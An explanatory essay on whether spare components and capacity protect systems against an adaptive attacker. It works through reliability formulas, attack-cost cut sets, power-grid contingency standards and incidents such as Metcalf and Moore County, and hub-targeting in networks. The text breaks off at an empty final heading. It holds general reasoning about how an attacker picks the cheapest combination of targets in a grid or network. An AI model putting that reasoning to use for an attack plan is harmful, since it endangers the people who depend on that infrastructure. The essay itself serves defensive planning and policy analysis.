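# Whether Redundancy Protects Against an Intelligent Attacker

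## Why spare components protect against chance failures

Redundancy means giving a system more components or more capacity than normal operation needs, so it still works after losing some. A waterworks that can supply its town with one pump installs three. A power line that normally carries half its rated load has spare capacity, so it can take over from a neighbouring line that trips. Engineers rely on spare components and spare capacity in aircraft, power grids, chemical plants and data centres, mainly because a second ordinary part tends to cost less than a single part that almost never breaks.

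The case for redundancy rests on probability. Parts break at random and seldom break together, so a few spares make a system much safer. An intelligent attacker, however, can choose which parts fail and when, and can look for a flaw that all the copies share. The question is how much protection spares still give against such an attacker, which could be a saboteur, a hostile state, or a misaligned AI, meaning an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend.

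### The arithmetic of spares

Suppose that each pump has a probability p of failing when the waterworks calls on it. The probability that pumps A and B both fail is the probability that A fails, times the probability that B fails given that A has failed. If the failures are independent, the loss of one component does not change the probability of losing another, so the second factor is simply p again and the product is p². Every further pump multiplies the result by p once more. For n pumps:

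P(all n fail) = p^n

With three pumps and p = 1%, this gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A single pump fails once in a hundred calls, so adding two spares makes total failure ten thousand times rarer without improving the pumps.

Engineers call this arrangement a parallel system. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, treats standby systems separately. In a standby system, the spare stays off until it has to replace a failed unit. A standby pump wears less, but somebody or something has to start it, and the start can fail too.

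Many systems need more than one survivor. A k-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n components work. Hillier, in a textbook chapter on reliability, gives the example of a truck with eight tyres that can keep going on any four, once the driver has rearranged them. A system that needs every one of its parts has k = n, and the waterworks that needs one pump has k = 1. To get the failure probability, one adds up the chances of all the outcomes that leave too few survivors:

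P(system fails) = sum, for i from 0 to k − 1, of C(n, i) × (1 − p)^i × p^(n − i)

Here i is the number of components still working, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n they are. When k = 1, only the term for i = 0 remains, and the formula reduces to p^n. If the town grows until it needs two of its three pumps, the sum has a term p³ for no working pump and a term 3(1 − p)p² for exactly one, for a total of about 3 in 10,000. The same three pumps are now about 300 times more likely to fail to meet the town's needs, because growth in demand has used up one of the spares.

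The same formula also applies to layers of redundancy. In NASA's *Binomial k out of n successes*, a spacecraft carries four gyroscopes and needs two. Each gyroscope has two sensors and works if at least one of them does. In thermal tests, a sensor's reliability was only 0.5255. Pairing the sensors raises each gyroscope's reliability to about 0.775, and needing only two of the four gyroscopes raises the reliability of the whole set to 0.962. The set fails about 4% of the time, even though each sensor fails almost half the time.

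### Failures with a common cause

Multiplying failure probabilities is valid only if the components fail independently, and real components are rarely quite independent. One flood can disable three pumps in the same basement, and two power supplies plugged into the same socket both stop working if it loses power. A chance event that disables several components at once is called a common-cause failure, and such failures can account for most of the remaining risk in well-built redundant systems.

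A widely used way to put it into the calculation is the beta-factor model. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, describe how it splits a component's failure rate in two: a share β belongs to failures with a common cause, and the remaining 1 − β to failures of that component alone. In the simplest version a common-cause event hits every copy. The station then loses all its pumps either through one shared event, with probability βp, or through n separate failures:

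P(all n fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The formula is approximate because the shared event and the separate failures can happen at once, but this changes the result very little. With β = 5% and three pumps at p = 1%, the shared event contributes 0.0005 and the separate failures less than 0.000001. All three pumps therefore fail together about 5 times in 10,000, roughly 500 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

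The figures below show the number of total failures per million calls on the station as the waterworks buys more pumps, with p = 1% throughout.

| Pumps installed | Independent failures | β = 5% | β = 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 590 | 1,572 |
| 3 | 1 | 501 | 1,501 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 500 | 1,500 |

Adding a second pump greatly reduces the risk in every column. A fourth adds almost no protection once there is a common cause, because no number of pumps brings the risk below βp. Redundancy can therefore reduce the failure probability by a factor of at most 1/β, which is 20 when β is 5%. To reduce it further, the operator has to lower β itself, for instance by moving one pump to another building.

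For a long time, the oil and gas industry took its values of β largely from expert judgement and nuclear data. Hauge and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and sorted the failures into independent and dependent ones. They suggested values of β from 11% for pressure safety valves to 20% for fire dampers, with most other equipment at 12 to 15%. The industry's 2013 data handbook had used 5 to 7% for the same equipment. They concluded that earlier predictions for redundant safety systems may have been too optimistic.

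These numbers are rough. The figure for fire dampers comes from 44 dangerous failures that had gone undetected until a test or a real demand, 23 of them in common-cause events. Some installations had no common-cause events for certain equipment, while others had far too many. PDS Forum's *PDS Data Handbook* (2021) has since updated the values of β and draws on much more data. The simple model is also crude because it assumes that every shared event disables all copies. Nuclear risk analysts mostly use finer models, in which an event can disable, say, two pumps of four.

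With these refinements, the calculation still deals with chance events. A flood, like a seal failing from wear, is no more likely to happen on the day it would do the most harm.

### Four sources of loss

The waterworks can lose its pumps in four ways, and the calculation suits them unequally well.

- Independent faults. A seal wears out in pump A while B and C run on. The formula p^n covers this.
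- Natural common causes. A flood fills the pump room, or a faulty software update stops every controller. The β term covers this, with whatever accuracy the data allow.
- An attacker with a fixed plan. Someone has settled in advance what to hit and how, and does not revise the plan. Imagine a computer worm that works on one model of controller: it stops every pump with that controller and leaves the others alone.
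- An adaptive attacker. This attacker studies the system and its defences, picks the most damaging attack within a budget, and changes plan when the defence changes.

For the defender, the worm is much like the flood. Although the attack is malicious, its probability and targets don't change when the defender rearranges the pumps. An analyst can estimate how likely the worm is to arrive and count the pumps it would stop, and a pump with a different controller would keep running.

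An adaptive attacker changes the failure probabilities of parts in response to how they are protected. Better seals on pump A don't change the chance that pump B fails, but a guard at pump A makes an attack on pump B more likely, since B is now the easier target. With such an attacker, a part's failure probability depends on how well the operator has protected everything else, so an engineer can't look it up in a handbook.

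Multiplying the probabilities also fails. Suppose an attacker can disable exactly two of the three pumps and is certain to do so. If the defender does not know which two, each pump has a two-in-three chance of being disabled, and the parallel formula gives (2/3)³, or about 30%, for the loss of all three. The true probability is zero because the attacker can disable only two, and it would rise to 100% if the attacker could disable one more.

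An attacker can also choose when to strike. If the operator takes one of the three pumps out of service for maintenance one day a month, random failures of the other two will hardly ever fall on that day. An attacker who knows the schedule can wait for it and then has only two pumps to disable.

Spares still help against such an attacker, but their benefit is measured on a different scale. Let c be the money, effort or risk of discovery involved in disabling one pump, and suppose that each pump needs its own attack. Stopping a k-of-n system then takes (n − k + 1) × c, because n − k + 1 is the smallest number of losses that leaves fewer than k pumps working. One more spare adds c to that total, whereas against independent faults the same spare cut the probability of total failure to a hundredth. An analyst may reasonably want to estimate the probability that anyone with a given budget will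 attack at all, but that estimate has to come from knowledge of the attackers.

### Cut sets and their cost

Real systems are seldom a plain row of identical pumps, so the attacker's bill needs a more general definition. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) supplies the main term. A cut set is a combination of failures that is enough to bring the system down. A minimal cut set has nothing to spare: take any one failure out of it and the system survives. For the waterworks, the diagram might run as follows:

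reservoir → pump A or pump B or pump C → valve V → town

Water reaches the town if at least one pump runs and the valve opens. The minimal cut sets are {V}, the valve alone, and {A, B, C}, all three pumps. Losing {A, V} would also stop the water, but that set is not minimal because losing V alone is enough.

A minimal cut set with a single member is a single point of failure. The N-1 criterion in power grids is meant to rule these out by requiring a grid to keep serving demand after the loss of any one component. NASA also warns about minimal cut sets made up of identical parts, because one manufacturing defect can make all of them fail at once and cancel the redundancy.

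In reliability work, analysts calculate a probability for each minimal cut set, add these up, and concentrate on the sets that contribute most. For an adaptive attacker the same list needs another ordering, by cost:

attack cost of the system = the smallest total cost of any minimal cut set

The two orderings can be opposite. Suppose the valve fails once in 10,000 calls and the pumps, as before, fail independently at 1% each. Nearly all the chance risk then lies in the valve, which is a hundred times more likely to stop the water than the three pumps together. But suppose also that the valve sits in a concrete vault and takes 10 units of effort to disable, while the pumps stand behind a wire fence and take 2 each. The attacker disables the three pumps, using 6 units. A fourth pump, which barely reduces the chance risk in this station, raises the effort needed to 8, and a fifth raises it to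 10. A sixth adds no protection against attack, because the attacker can disable the valve with 10 units.

Researchers have worked out the same idea for industrial control systems, the computers and sensors that run plants. In one small network, an actuator (a device that moves something, such as a valve) takes its orders from program d. Program d needs the output of program b and a reading from either sensor a or sensor c. Only the sensors are redundant. *Identifying Security-Critical Cyber-Physical Components in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) puts the cost of compromising d at 10 and b at 5, but the lowest-cost attack is on the two sensors together. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019), which uses the same network, gives that pair a cost of 4. The costs are invented for illustration, but in general the lowest-cost cut set (a set of components whose combined loss stops the system) need not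 be the smallest, and a redundant part of a system can be its weakest.

Adding up the attacker's costs part by part can also mislead, because one barrier may protect several parts. *Assessing Cyber-Physical Security in Industrial Control Systems* (Barrère, Hankin and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which sensors a and c sit behind a single fence that costs the attacker 3 to get past. Sensor a also has an alarm, which costs 2 to defeat, and program b sits in a locked container, which costs 7. The attacker crosses the fence only once, so disabling both sensors costs 5, less than disabling b. Adding the sensors' separate costs, 5 for a and 3 for c, counts the fence twice and gives 8, which wrongly makes b look like the weak point. A flaw that all copies share has the same effect, since the attacker has to find it only once and can then use it on every copy.

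In a network of this kind, finding the cut set that takes the least effort to attack is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large case. This gives the defender little protection in practice, because Barrère and colleagues judged their solver feasible on randomly generated networks of up to 10,000 nodes, and an attacker who has the plant's diagrams can run the same search.

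## How power-grid standards choose which losses to survive

Grid operators keep the grid in a state in which it would survive any one loss from a list that planners draw up in advance. They do not search for the lowest-cost attack every time demand changes. The industry calls each listed loss a contingency. The simplest list contains the loss of each individual generator, line and transformer, and a grid that would survive any one of these losses meets the N-1 criterion.

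### Testing the loss of one component

Computers in the control room repeat the test through the day. Each run has to finish within minutes, half an hour at most, because by then the state of the grid will have changed. Planners run the same test on forecasts for years ahead. The steps are these:

1. Record the state of the grid: what each generator produces, what each town draws, and which lines are in service.
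2. List the contingencies.
3. Remove one contingency from the model and solve the power flow, which means calculating how much power every remaining line would carry.
4. Compare each flow with the limit of its line, and check that voltages stay within their range.
5. If a line would overload, change the output of the generators until it no longer would. Then go on to the next contingency.

Step 3 takes a calculation because an operator cannot send power down a chosen line. Power spreads over all the paths between the generators and the customers. In a common simplification, the flow on the line between points i and j is:

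flow from i to j = (θi − θj) / xij

Here θ is the phase angle at each point, which is how far the alternating voltage there runs ahead of or behind the rest of the grid, and x is the line's reactance, its opposition to alternating current. At every point the power coming in must equal the power going out, and these balances together determine all the angles and hence all the flows. When line k drops out, its flow moves to the other lines in fixed proportions:

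flow on line l after the loss = flow on l before + d × flow on k before

The factor d depends only on the network's layout and reactances, so a computer can calculate it once and use it to screen thousands of contingencies quickly.

The operator has to correct a problem before anything fails. A protective relay may automatically disconnect an overloaded line, and its power then moves to the next line, which may overload in turn. This chain of failures, called a cascade, can spread faster than people in a control room can respond.

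Suppose a town draws 100 MW over three identical lines, each with a limit of 50 MW. Each line normally carries about 33 MW. If line A fails, half of its flow moves to B and half to C, so d is 1/2 and each surviving line carries 33.3 + 16.7 = 50 MW, exactly its limit. The same holds if B or C fails, so the town meets N-1.

Now suppose that line C can carry only 40 MW. That is enough on a normal day, but if A or B failed, C would have to carry 50 MW. The operator therefore reduces the total flow on the three lines to 80 MW in advance, and a generator inside the town supplies the other 20 MW. That generator may be expensive to run, and the town pays for it even on days when no line fails.

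If each of the three 50 MW lines in the earlier example is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others, then two or more are out about 0.03% of the time, or some 2.6 hours a year, as with the waterworks that needs two of its three pumps. With two lines out, the remaining line can carry only 50 MW, so the operator has to cut off customers who draw the other 50 MW, which engineers call load shedding.

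An attacker who can cut two lines is certain to cause the same loss of half the load, and can choose the coldest evening of the year to do it. Cutting only one line causes no load shedding, so the N-1 criterion means that an attacker here must cut at least two, although engineers developed the rule with breakdowns in mind.

### Which multiple losses count

In North America, the list of losses the grid must survive comes from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's binding reliability standards. The version of its planning standard that took effect in 2023, TPL-001-5.1, covers much more than single losses.

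| Category | What the planner removes | What may happen to customers |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | Nothing | All keep their supply |
| P1 | One generator, line, transformer or similar device | No load shedding, with narrow exceptions |
| P2 | One line section, or whatever a single fault inside a substation disconnects | Mostly no load shedding above 300 kV; often allowed below |
| P3 | A generator and then, after the operator has readjusted the grid, one more component | No load shedding, with narrow exceptions |
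| P4 | Whatever a fault disconnects when a circuit breaker sticks | Mostly no load shedding above 300 kV; allowed below |
| P5 | Whatever a fault disconnects when part of the protection system fails | No load shedding above 300 kV; allowed below |
| P6 | Two components other than generators, with time to readjust in between | Load shedding allowed |
| P7 | Two circuits on the same towers | Load shedding allowed |
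| Extreme events | For example two components with no time to readjust, a whole substation, or all lines in one corridor | No required outcome |

The grid must remain stable and avoid cascading outages in every category from P0 to P7, including those in which the operator may shed load. Customers whose only connection was the failed equipment can lose power in every category except P0.

Planners study the extreme events they expect to be worst. If a study shows a cascade, they must evaluate measures that would make the event less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require them to carry out those measures.

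Where the line falls depends partly on how likely a loss is to happen by chance. Losing two circuits on the same towers is a planning event because one storm or collapsed tower can take out both. Losing two circuits on separate routes at the same moment can hurt the town just as much, but it counts as extreme because it seldom happens by chance. The standard even exempts circuits that share towers for a mile or less. A tower is unlikely to fall by chance on such a short stretch, but an attacker could cut both circuits there.

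Timing matters in the same way. If two lines fail an hour apart, the operator can readjust the generators in between, and the pair belongs to P6. If they fail within a minute of each other, the pair is an extreme event. Random failures are rarely that close together, but an attacker with two teams can time them that way.

Operators in continental Europe sort losses in a similar way. They class the loss of a line, a generator or a transformer as normal and the loss of two generators or a double-circuit line as exceptional, and they plan for both. They leave the loss of an entire substation out of planning because it is rare and its effects are hard to predict.

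An adaptive attacker, however, can make a rare combination happen precisely because the grid has no plan for it.

### The number of combinations

The obvious remedy would be to test every combination of k losses, which engineers call N-k. The number of combinations grows very fast. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 single losses to test, but the number of pairs is:

10,000 × 9,999 / 2 = 49,995,000

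There are about 167 billion sets of three. If one power-flow calculation takes a hundredth of a second, a single processor can test all the single losses in 100 seconds, all the pairs in about six days and all the sets of three in about 53 years. A thousand processors could test the pairs in about eight minutes and the sets of three in 19 days, but they would need more than a century to test the sets of four.

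Planners therefore use judgement to select the combinations most likely to cause trouble. They miss fewer dangerous combinations than one might expect from the number they skip, because two components at opposite ends of a grid often have little effect on each other. An attacker does not need to check every combination either, since one damaging combination is enough and optimisation methods can search for it directly.

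Besides, an attacker on the ground strikes sites, and there are far fewer sites than components. A region with 1,000 substations has 499,500 pairs, which the same single processor could test in under an hour and a half. A dynamic simulation, which follows the grid moment by moment after a loss, takes much longer, but computing time is still a weak reason for leaving out attacks on two sites. The cost of surviving the attacks that the test would find is a stronger reason.

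### What N-1 achieves at its price

The town with three lines pays for 150 MW of capacity to bring in 100 MW. To survive any two losses, it would have to pay for 200 MW. Smaller lines reduce the spare capacity needed. With 10 MW lines, the town needs eleven to survive any one loss (N-1) and twelve to survive any two (N-2). If it has eleven and an attacker cuts two, it loses only a tenth of its supply. But many small lines cost more to build than a few large ones. Planners generally find N-1 sufficient where peak demand stays below about 70% of capacity. In grids that run closer to their limits, even N-2 may be too weak, so planners consider how likely each individual loss is.

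The margin that N-1 provides does not depend on why a line failed. A line disabled by gunfire affects the rest of the grid in much the same way as one disabled by lightning. Utilities regularly lose transmission towers to weather and malicious damage, and according to the Congressional Research Service's *Physical Security of the U.S. Power Grid*, attacks on towers have generally not led to widespread or long outages.

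The best-known test came on 16 April 2013, at the Metcalf substation near San Jose, California. Power Magazine's *Grid Security Gets Physical* (2014) recounts that the attackers first cut telecommunications cables, then fired rifles at the site for about 19 minutes and knocked out 17 large transformers on a supply route to Silicon Valley. The utility that owned the site, Pacific Gas & Electric, rerouted power and avoided a blackout, but needed nearly a month to bring the substation back into service.

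The Metcalf attack disabled 17 transformers, far more than the single loss that N-1 covers, but they were all at one substation, and the grid could manage without it. The Congressional Research Service writes that planners generally prepare for the loss of one high-voltage substation, even though TPL-001 classes it as an extreme event, and that losing several at once could exceed a region's ability to reroute power. The timing probably helped too, since demand is low between one and two in the morning in April. Metcalf is therefore good evidence that spare capacity can absorb a serious attack on one site when demand is low, but weak evidence about whether it could absorb an attack on two sites on a summer afternoon.

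### The nine substations

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) is the US regulator that approves NERC's standards. Before Metcalf, its chairman, Jon Wellinghoff, commissioned a study of what a physical attack could do to the grid. FERC kept the study internal, but the Wall Street Journal reported on it in March 2014. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary of press accounts, a power-flow analysis identified 30 critical high-voltage substations, and losing as few as nine of them at peak demand could cause a "coast-to-coast blackout".

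The number nine depends on the mainland United States having three grids that run largely separately, so that an attacker would have to bring down each of them. Wellinghoff had told a public meeting in April 2013, according to Power Magazine, that four substations would be enough in the eastern grid, three in the western and two in Texas. On these figures, an attacker would have to disable two to four substations to black out one grid.

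Critics disputed the finding and objected to its publication. Officials at the US Department of Energy concluded that the study rested on "highly unlikely assumptions" and that losing the substations would not have the consequence it described. Two FERC commissioners objected mainly on other grounds. Philip Moeller feared that publicity would encourage copycats, and he also called the US grid robust enough to respond to attacks. John Norris feared that money would go to physical security instead of modernising the grid.

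Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because they cannot inspect the model. But other sources support the weaker claim that losing a few well-chosen substations could black out a region. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment estimated that destroying two or three substations nearly simultaneously would in most cases cause a serious blackout of a region or a utility, though the blackout would be short where local supply and demand were roughly balanced. It estimated that destroying more than three would cause long blackouts in many areas. The Congressional Research Service reports that most analysts consider severe regional outages technically possible, but the actual risk, which depends on who might attack and what they know, remains an open question.

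### CIP-014 and attacks on several sites

In March 2014, no reliability standard specifically required utilities to protect the grid from physical attack. FERC gave NERC 90 days that month to propose one, and approved the result, CIP-014, that November in *Order No. 802* (2014).

The standard relies on hardening, which means making existing components harder to disable, at a small number of sites. The Congressional Research Service's *NERC Standards for Bulk Power Physical Security* describes the procedure. Owners of substations at 500 kV and above, and of some between 200 and 499 kV, must identify which of their sites could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading within an interconnection if damaged. An independent party checks the result. For each qualifying site, the owner or operator assesses the threats and writes a security plan, which an independent party also reviews.

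FERC's *Physical Security Reliability Standard* (2014), the proposal that preceded the final order, describes how an owner could test a substation. The owner disconnects every line to it in a computer model and checks whether the disturbance spreads over a significant area. This is the N-1 procedure with a whole substation as the component, and it finds single points of failure, which are cut sets containing only one substation.

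The Foundation for Resilient Societies, a non-profit group, asked FERC to reconsider. It argued that an intelligent and organised adversary would aim for several failures at once, and would "thereby overwhelm N-1 resilience planning". FERC's *Order Denying Rehearing* (2015) confirms that CIP-014 does not require owners to consider simultaneous attacks on several facilities when they assess how critical a facility is. FERC saw no need for this requirement, reasoning that owners who protect each critical facility also protect those facilities against simultaneous attacks.

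That reasoning holds for sites that are critical on their own, but not for sites that matter only in combination. In the town with three lines, a search for individually critical lines finds none, yet losing any two cuts off half the load. FERC recognised the distinction but wrote that it was not prepared to extend the standard to facilities "not individually critical" so early in the industry's experience with the new rules. It said that its priority was the most critical sites and that it remained open to a different approach later.

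Five years later, FERC held to the same position. A private complainant, Michael Mabee, argued among other things that the standard should cover power plants, because someone could attack a plant during extreme weather or while another generator was out of service. FERC replied in its *Order Denying Complaint* (2020) that the standard was not meant to address multiple attacks, let alone attacks combined with weather or outages. It relied on redundancy to justify exempting power plants, because single plants are limited in size, other plants can make up for a lost one, and planners design the transmission system to cope with the loss. In Mabee's scenario, the attacker waits until the other plants have less spare capacity.

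Utilities and researchers also raised practical doubts, which Power Magazine collected. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs a large grid in the Pacific Northwest, told NERC that nobody could fully protect all critical sites from a determined attacker and that the list of possible barriers was endless. The Battelle Memorial Institute, a research organisation, pointed out that suddenly adding fences and cameras at a few sites would show an attacker which sites mattered most. It also called for regional assessments across company boundaries, because a site may matter far more to a neighbouring company than to its owner.

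### Moore County and the 2026 revision

A series of attacks in late 2022 reopened the question. *CIP-014-4 Approved*, by the grid-security consultancy Ampyx Cyber, reports that attackers struck six substations in Oregon and Washington that November and that five of the attacks disrupted power. On 3 December someone shot at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina. The damage also forced five undamaged substations out of service, and about 42,000 customers (about 45,000 according to Utility Dive) lost power during a cold spell.

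The Moore County failure was serious but local. CIP-014 is meant to prevent instability and cascading failures across an interconnection, and neither occurred. A 2016 rifle attack in Utah had already exposed the same limit. It left 13,000 rural customers without power for up to eight hours, according to the Congressional Research Service. The substation ran at 69 kV, far below the voltages CIP-014 covers.

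Within two weeks of the Moore County attack, FERC told NERC to study whether the standard covered enough sites, whether its risk assessment was adequate, and whether every transmission substation and primary control centre should have a minimum level of protection. In April 2023, NERC advised against widening the coverage. It had found no evidence that broader criteria would identify more critical substations, and it said that the existing rule "appropriately focuses limited industry resources". It also rejected a uniform minimum, because a fixed set of protections would not account for site-specific threats and would not stop a sophisticated or coordinated attack. It preferred to combine security with resilience measures such as spare equipment and readiness to respond.

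The argument about limited resources has some force, because the North American grid has tens of thousands of substations. The finding about critical substations is less informative. NERC counted a substation as critical if its loss alone could destabilise the grid, so a broader search using that definition would still miss substations that endanger the grid only when two are lost together. A uniform minimum level of protection that fails against a sophisticated team may still stop a lone gunman. Utility Dive reports nearly 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, up 10.5% from 2021, most of them gunfire, intrusion, tampering or vandalism. Mike Hamilton, a security executive outside NERC, told the outlet that he found the recommendation "curious" and that the rule-making process was too slow for a known and common threat. RTO Insider's *CIP-014* news page reports that panellists at a FERC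 and NERC conference on the subject opposed mandatory minimum rules.

NERC found that owners carried out the risk assessment inconsistently and not always with the rigour usual in grid planning. It attributed this to vague wording in the standard and set up a team to rewrite it. According to NERC's *Project Update With PJM* (2025), topics in the industry comments on the third draft included how much lost load or generation should count as unacceptable and how to treat stations close to one another.

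On 10 September 2026 FERC (2026) approved the new version, CIP-014-4. It takes effect on 1 October 2028, and CIP-014-3 remains in force until then. According to Ampyx Cyber, owners will need a documented method, must run dynamic simulations, and must include neighbouring substations within 1,500 feet (about 450 metres) in their models. The proximity rule extends the analysis slightly beyond single sites, presumably because one group of attackers could reach both substations. It does not cover two substations on opposite sides of a city. The criteria for which owners the standard covers have not changed, and there is still no minimum protection for substations outside it.

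FERC has gone further on cyberattacks. In March 2026 it approved CIP-003-11, which NERC had proposed to reduce the risk from a coordinated cyberattack on low-impact facilities, according to FERC's *Order No. 918; Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11*. Losing any one of these facilities would do the grid limited harm, much like the substations that the Foundation for Resilient Societies had in mind in 2015. According to FERC's announcement, the standard adds baseline security controls, the sort of minimum that NERC had rejected for physical protection. The difference may be partly because a rifle attack on twenty substations needs people at twenty sites, whereas one flaw in a shared controller can expose them all.

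## How removing hubs breaks networks that survive random losses

An attacker who can hit several substations still has to choose which ones. Network researchers study this choice on a simplified map of points, called nodes, and the links between them. A node can stand for a substation, a router or an airport. The map leaves out voltages, line limits and traffic, and shows only which nodes can still reach one another after some are removed. Redundancy here means more than one path between two nodes.

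A node's degree is its number of links, and a hub is a node with far more links than most others. Designers with a fixed number of links can spread them evenly or concentrate them on hubs. The choice has little effect on how well the network survives ordinary breakdowns, but a large effect on how well it survives an attacker who knows where the hubs are.

### The experiments of 2000

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the homogeneous network, links ran between randomly chosen nodes, so most nodes had close to the average of four links. The other network grew one node at a time, and each new node was more likely to link to nodes that already had many links. This growth produces a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power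 of k (here k^−3), so most nodes have very few links and a small number have a great many. In a smaller pair of networks with 130 nodes each, the five best-connected nodes linked directly to 27% of the others in the homogeneous network and to more than 60% in the scale-free one.

The three physicists then removed nodes, along with their links, in two ways. They picked nodes at random to imitate breakdowns, and they removed the best-connected node, then the next best, and so on, to imitate an attack. As they went, they measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes and the size of the largest cluster, which is the largest group of nodes that can all still reach one another.

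Removing a random 5% of the nodes left path lengths in the scale-free network unchanged, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled the average path length. Random losses nearly always hit nodes with few links, which hardly any paths run through. In the homogeneous network, path lengths rose slowly, and at about the same rate whether the nodes removed were random or the best connected.

The researchers also tested a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes and 12,200 links. Randomly removing 2.5% of the nodes had no effect on path lengths, although that is more than seven times the share of Internet routers out of order at any time, about 0.33%. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled path lengths, and the network broke up after about 3%, or fewer than 200 nodes, had been removed. A sample of the World Wide Web with 325,729 pages broke up after the loss of its best-connected 6.7%.

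Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge compare random and targeted removals on a map of Gnutella, a file-sharing network, whose largest cluster had 574 nodes. Removing 20% of all nodes at random (nearly 160) reduced the cluster to 427, while removing just the 22 best-connected nodes reduced it to 301. Each targeted removal therefore shrank the cluster by about twelve nodes on average, compared with about one for each random removal.

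Average path length is an awkward measure once a network has split, because two nodes with no path between them are infinitely far apart. Leaving such pairs out can make a broken network look healthy. *Efficiency of Scale-Free Networks*, by Crucitti, Latora and colleagues, gives an example with five nodes. At first all five can reach one another, and the paths average 1.3 links. After two are cut off, the paths among the other three average 1 link, which looks like an improvement. The paper therefore averages the inverse of the distance and counts an unreachable pair as zero, which gives the connected network a score of 0.85 and the broken one 0.30. Scale-free networks show the same pattern on this measure, with high tolerance of random losses and extreme vulnerability to the loss of a few crucial nodes. *Robustness and Vulnerability of Scale-Free Random Graphs*, by the mathematicians Bollobás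 and Riordan, reached the same conclusion by analysing a precisely defined version of the growth model.

### The threshold for random failures

How many random failures a network can take depends on what one finds by following its links. Pick a link at random and follow it to the node at its end. A node with 22 links is eleven times as likely to be there as a node with two, because eleven times as many links lead to it. The average degree of the node one arrives at is therefore higher than the average degree in the network. It equals

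κ = (mean of the squared degrees) / (mean degree)

One of that node's links is the one just used, which leaves κ − 1 to go on with. If a fraction f of all nodes has failed at random, each of these links leads to a working node with probability 1 − f. A large cluster survives as long as every link leads on to more than one further link on average, and it disappears when the number falls to one:

(κ − 1) × (1 − f) = 1, so f = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

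Cohen, Erez and colleagues derived this threshold slightly differently in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns* (2000). They showed that random failures change κ to κ(1 − f) + f and that the network falls apart when this value reaches 2, which gives the same formula. The formula holds for very large networks whose links are random except that each node's degree is fixed.

In a scale-free network, the share of nodes with k links falls as k^−α. If α is below 3, the mean squared degree keeps growing as the network grows, so κ has no upper limit and the threshold approaches 100%. Cohen and his colleagues took α to be about 2.5 for the Internet, which makes κ roughly the cube root of the number of nodes. With a million nodes, κ is about 100, so about 99% of the nodes would have to fail before the large cluster disappeared. But in their simulations with α = 3.5, the network fell apart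 after about half the nodes had failed.

For a network whose links run between nodes chosen at random, κ is the mean degree plus one. Albert and Barabási's *Statistical Mechanics of Complex Networks* therefore gives its threshold as 1 − 1/(mean degree), which is 75% for the homogeneous network with four links per node. The 2000 experiment put this threshold at about 28%. *Nature* printed an *Erratum* to the paper in January 2001. Since 28% is far too low, the other break-up points from those simulations, including the 3% for the Internet, are best treated as rough. The thresholds below come from the formula.

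### A network with two kinds of nodes

Suppose that 9,000 of 10,000 nodes have two links each and the other 1,000 are hubs with 22 links each. The mean degree is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22 = 4, so this network has 20,000 links, the same number as the networks in the experiment. The mean squared degree is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 484 = 52, so κ = 52/4 = 13. The threshold for random failures is 1 − 1/12, or about 92%.

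Removing the 1,000 hubs instead leaves only short chains. The small nodes have 18,000 of the 40,000 link ends, or 45%. A surviving link leads to a small node with one other link, which has only a 45% chance of leading to another surviving node. Each surviving link therefore leads to 0.45 further links on average, far less than the one needed. On average, a surviving node can reach fewer than two others.

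The attacker does not need to remove every hub. If a share h of the hubs survives, each link leads to 0.45 + 0.55 × 21 × h further links. This equals one when h is 1/21, so the network falls apart once the attacker has removed about 952 hubs, or 9.5% of all nodes.

The same method gives thresholds for other ways to place 20,000 links among 10,000 nodes. In the last column, the attacker removes nodes in order of their original degree.

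| Network | κ | Random failures needed | Targeted removals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every node has 4 links | 4 | 67% | 67% |
| Links between randomly chosen nodes | 5 | 75% | 36% |
| 90% of nodes have 2 links, 10% have 22 | 13 | 92% | 9.5% |

All three networks are equally redundant if redundancy is measured by the number of links. The one with hubs tolerates the most breakdowns but the fewest attacks. When every node has four links, an attacker gains nothing from a list of the best-connected nodes, so the thresholds for breakdowns and attacks are the same.

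In practice, the high threshold for random failures adds little protection. If about 0.3% of the nodes are out of order at any time, a network that tolerates 67% is as safe as one that tolerates 92%. A damaged network also works less well than the threshold suggests. After random failures remove half the nodes of the network with hubs, only about 3,100 of the 5,000 surviving nodes can still reach one another. Hubs do shorten paths. Albert, Jeong and Barabási found that their undamaged scale-free network had shorter paths than the homogeneous one with the same number of links.

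In *Impact of Random Failures and Attacks on Poisson and Power-Law Random Networks*, Magnien, Latapy and Guillaume reviewed the proofs and ran their own experiments. They agreed that the basic results are true but found them much less striking in practice than most people think. They wrote that the differences between failures and attacks are not so large and have simple explanations.

In the network with two kinds of nodes, removing 952 hubs takes out relatively few nodes but deletes 77% of all links. Suppose that disabling a node takes one unit of effort per link, because large hubs have more equipment and better guards. Disabling the 952 hubs then takes about 21,000 units, compared with about 36,700 for the 9,167 nodes that would have to fail at random to break the network. Choosing the targets reduces the number of nodes almost tenfold, but it reduces the total effort by less than half.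 Hubs are a severe weakness only if they are easy to disable for their size. That is true of a hub that is one router in an unlocked cupboard, but not of an Internet provider with hundreds of buildings.

### Better ways to choose targets

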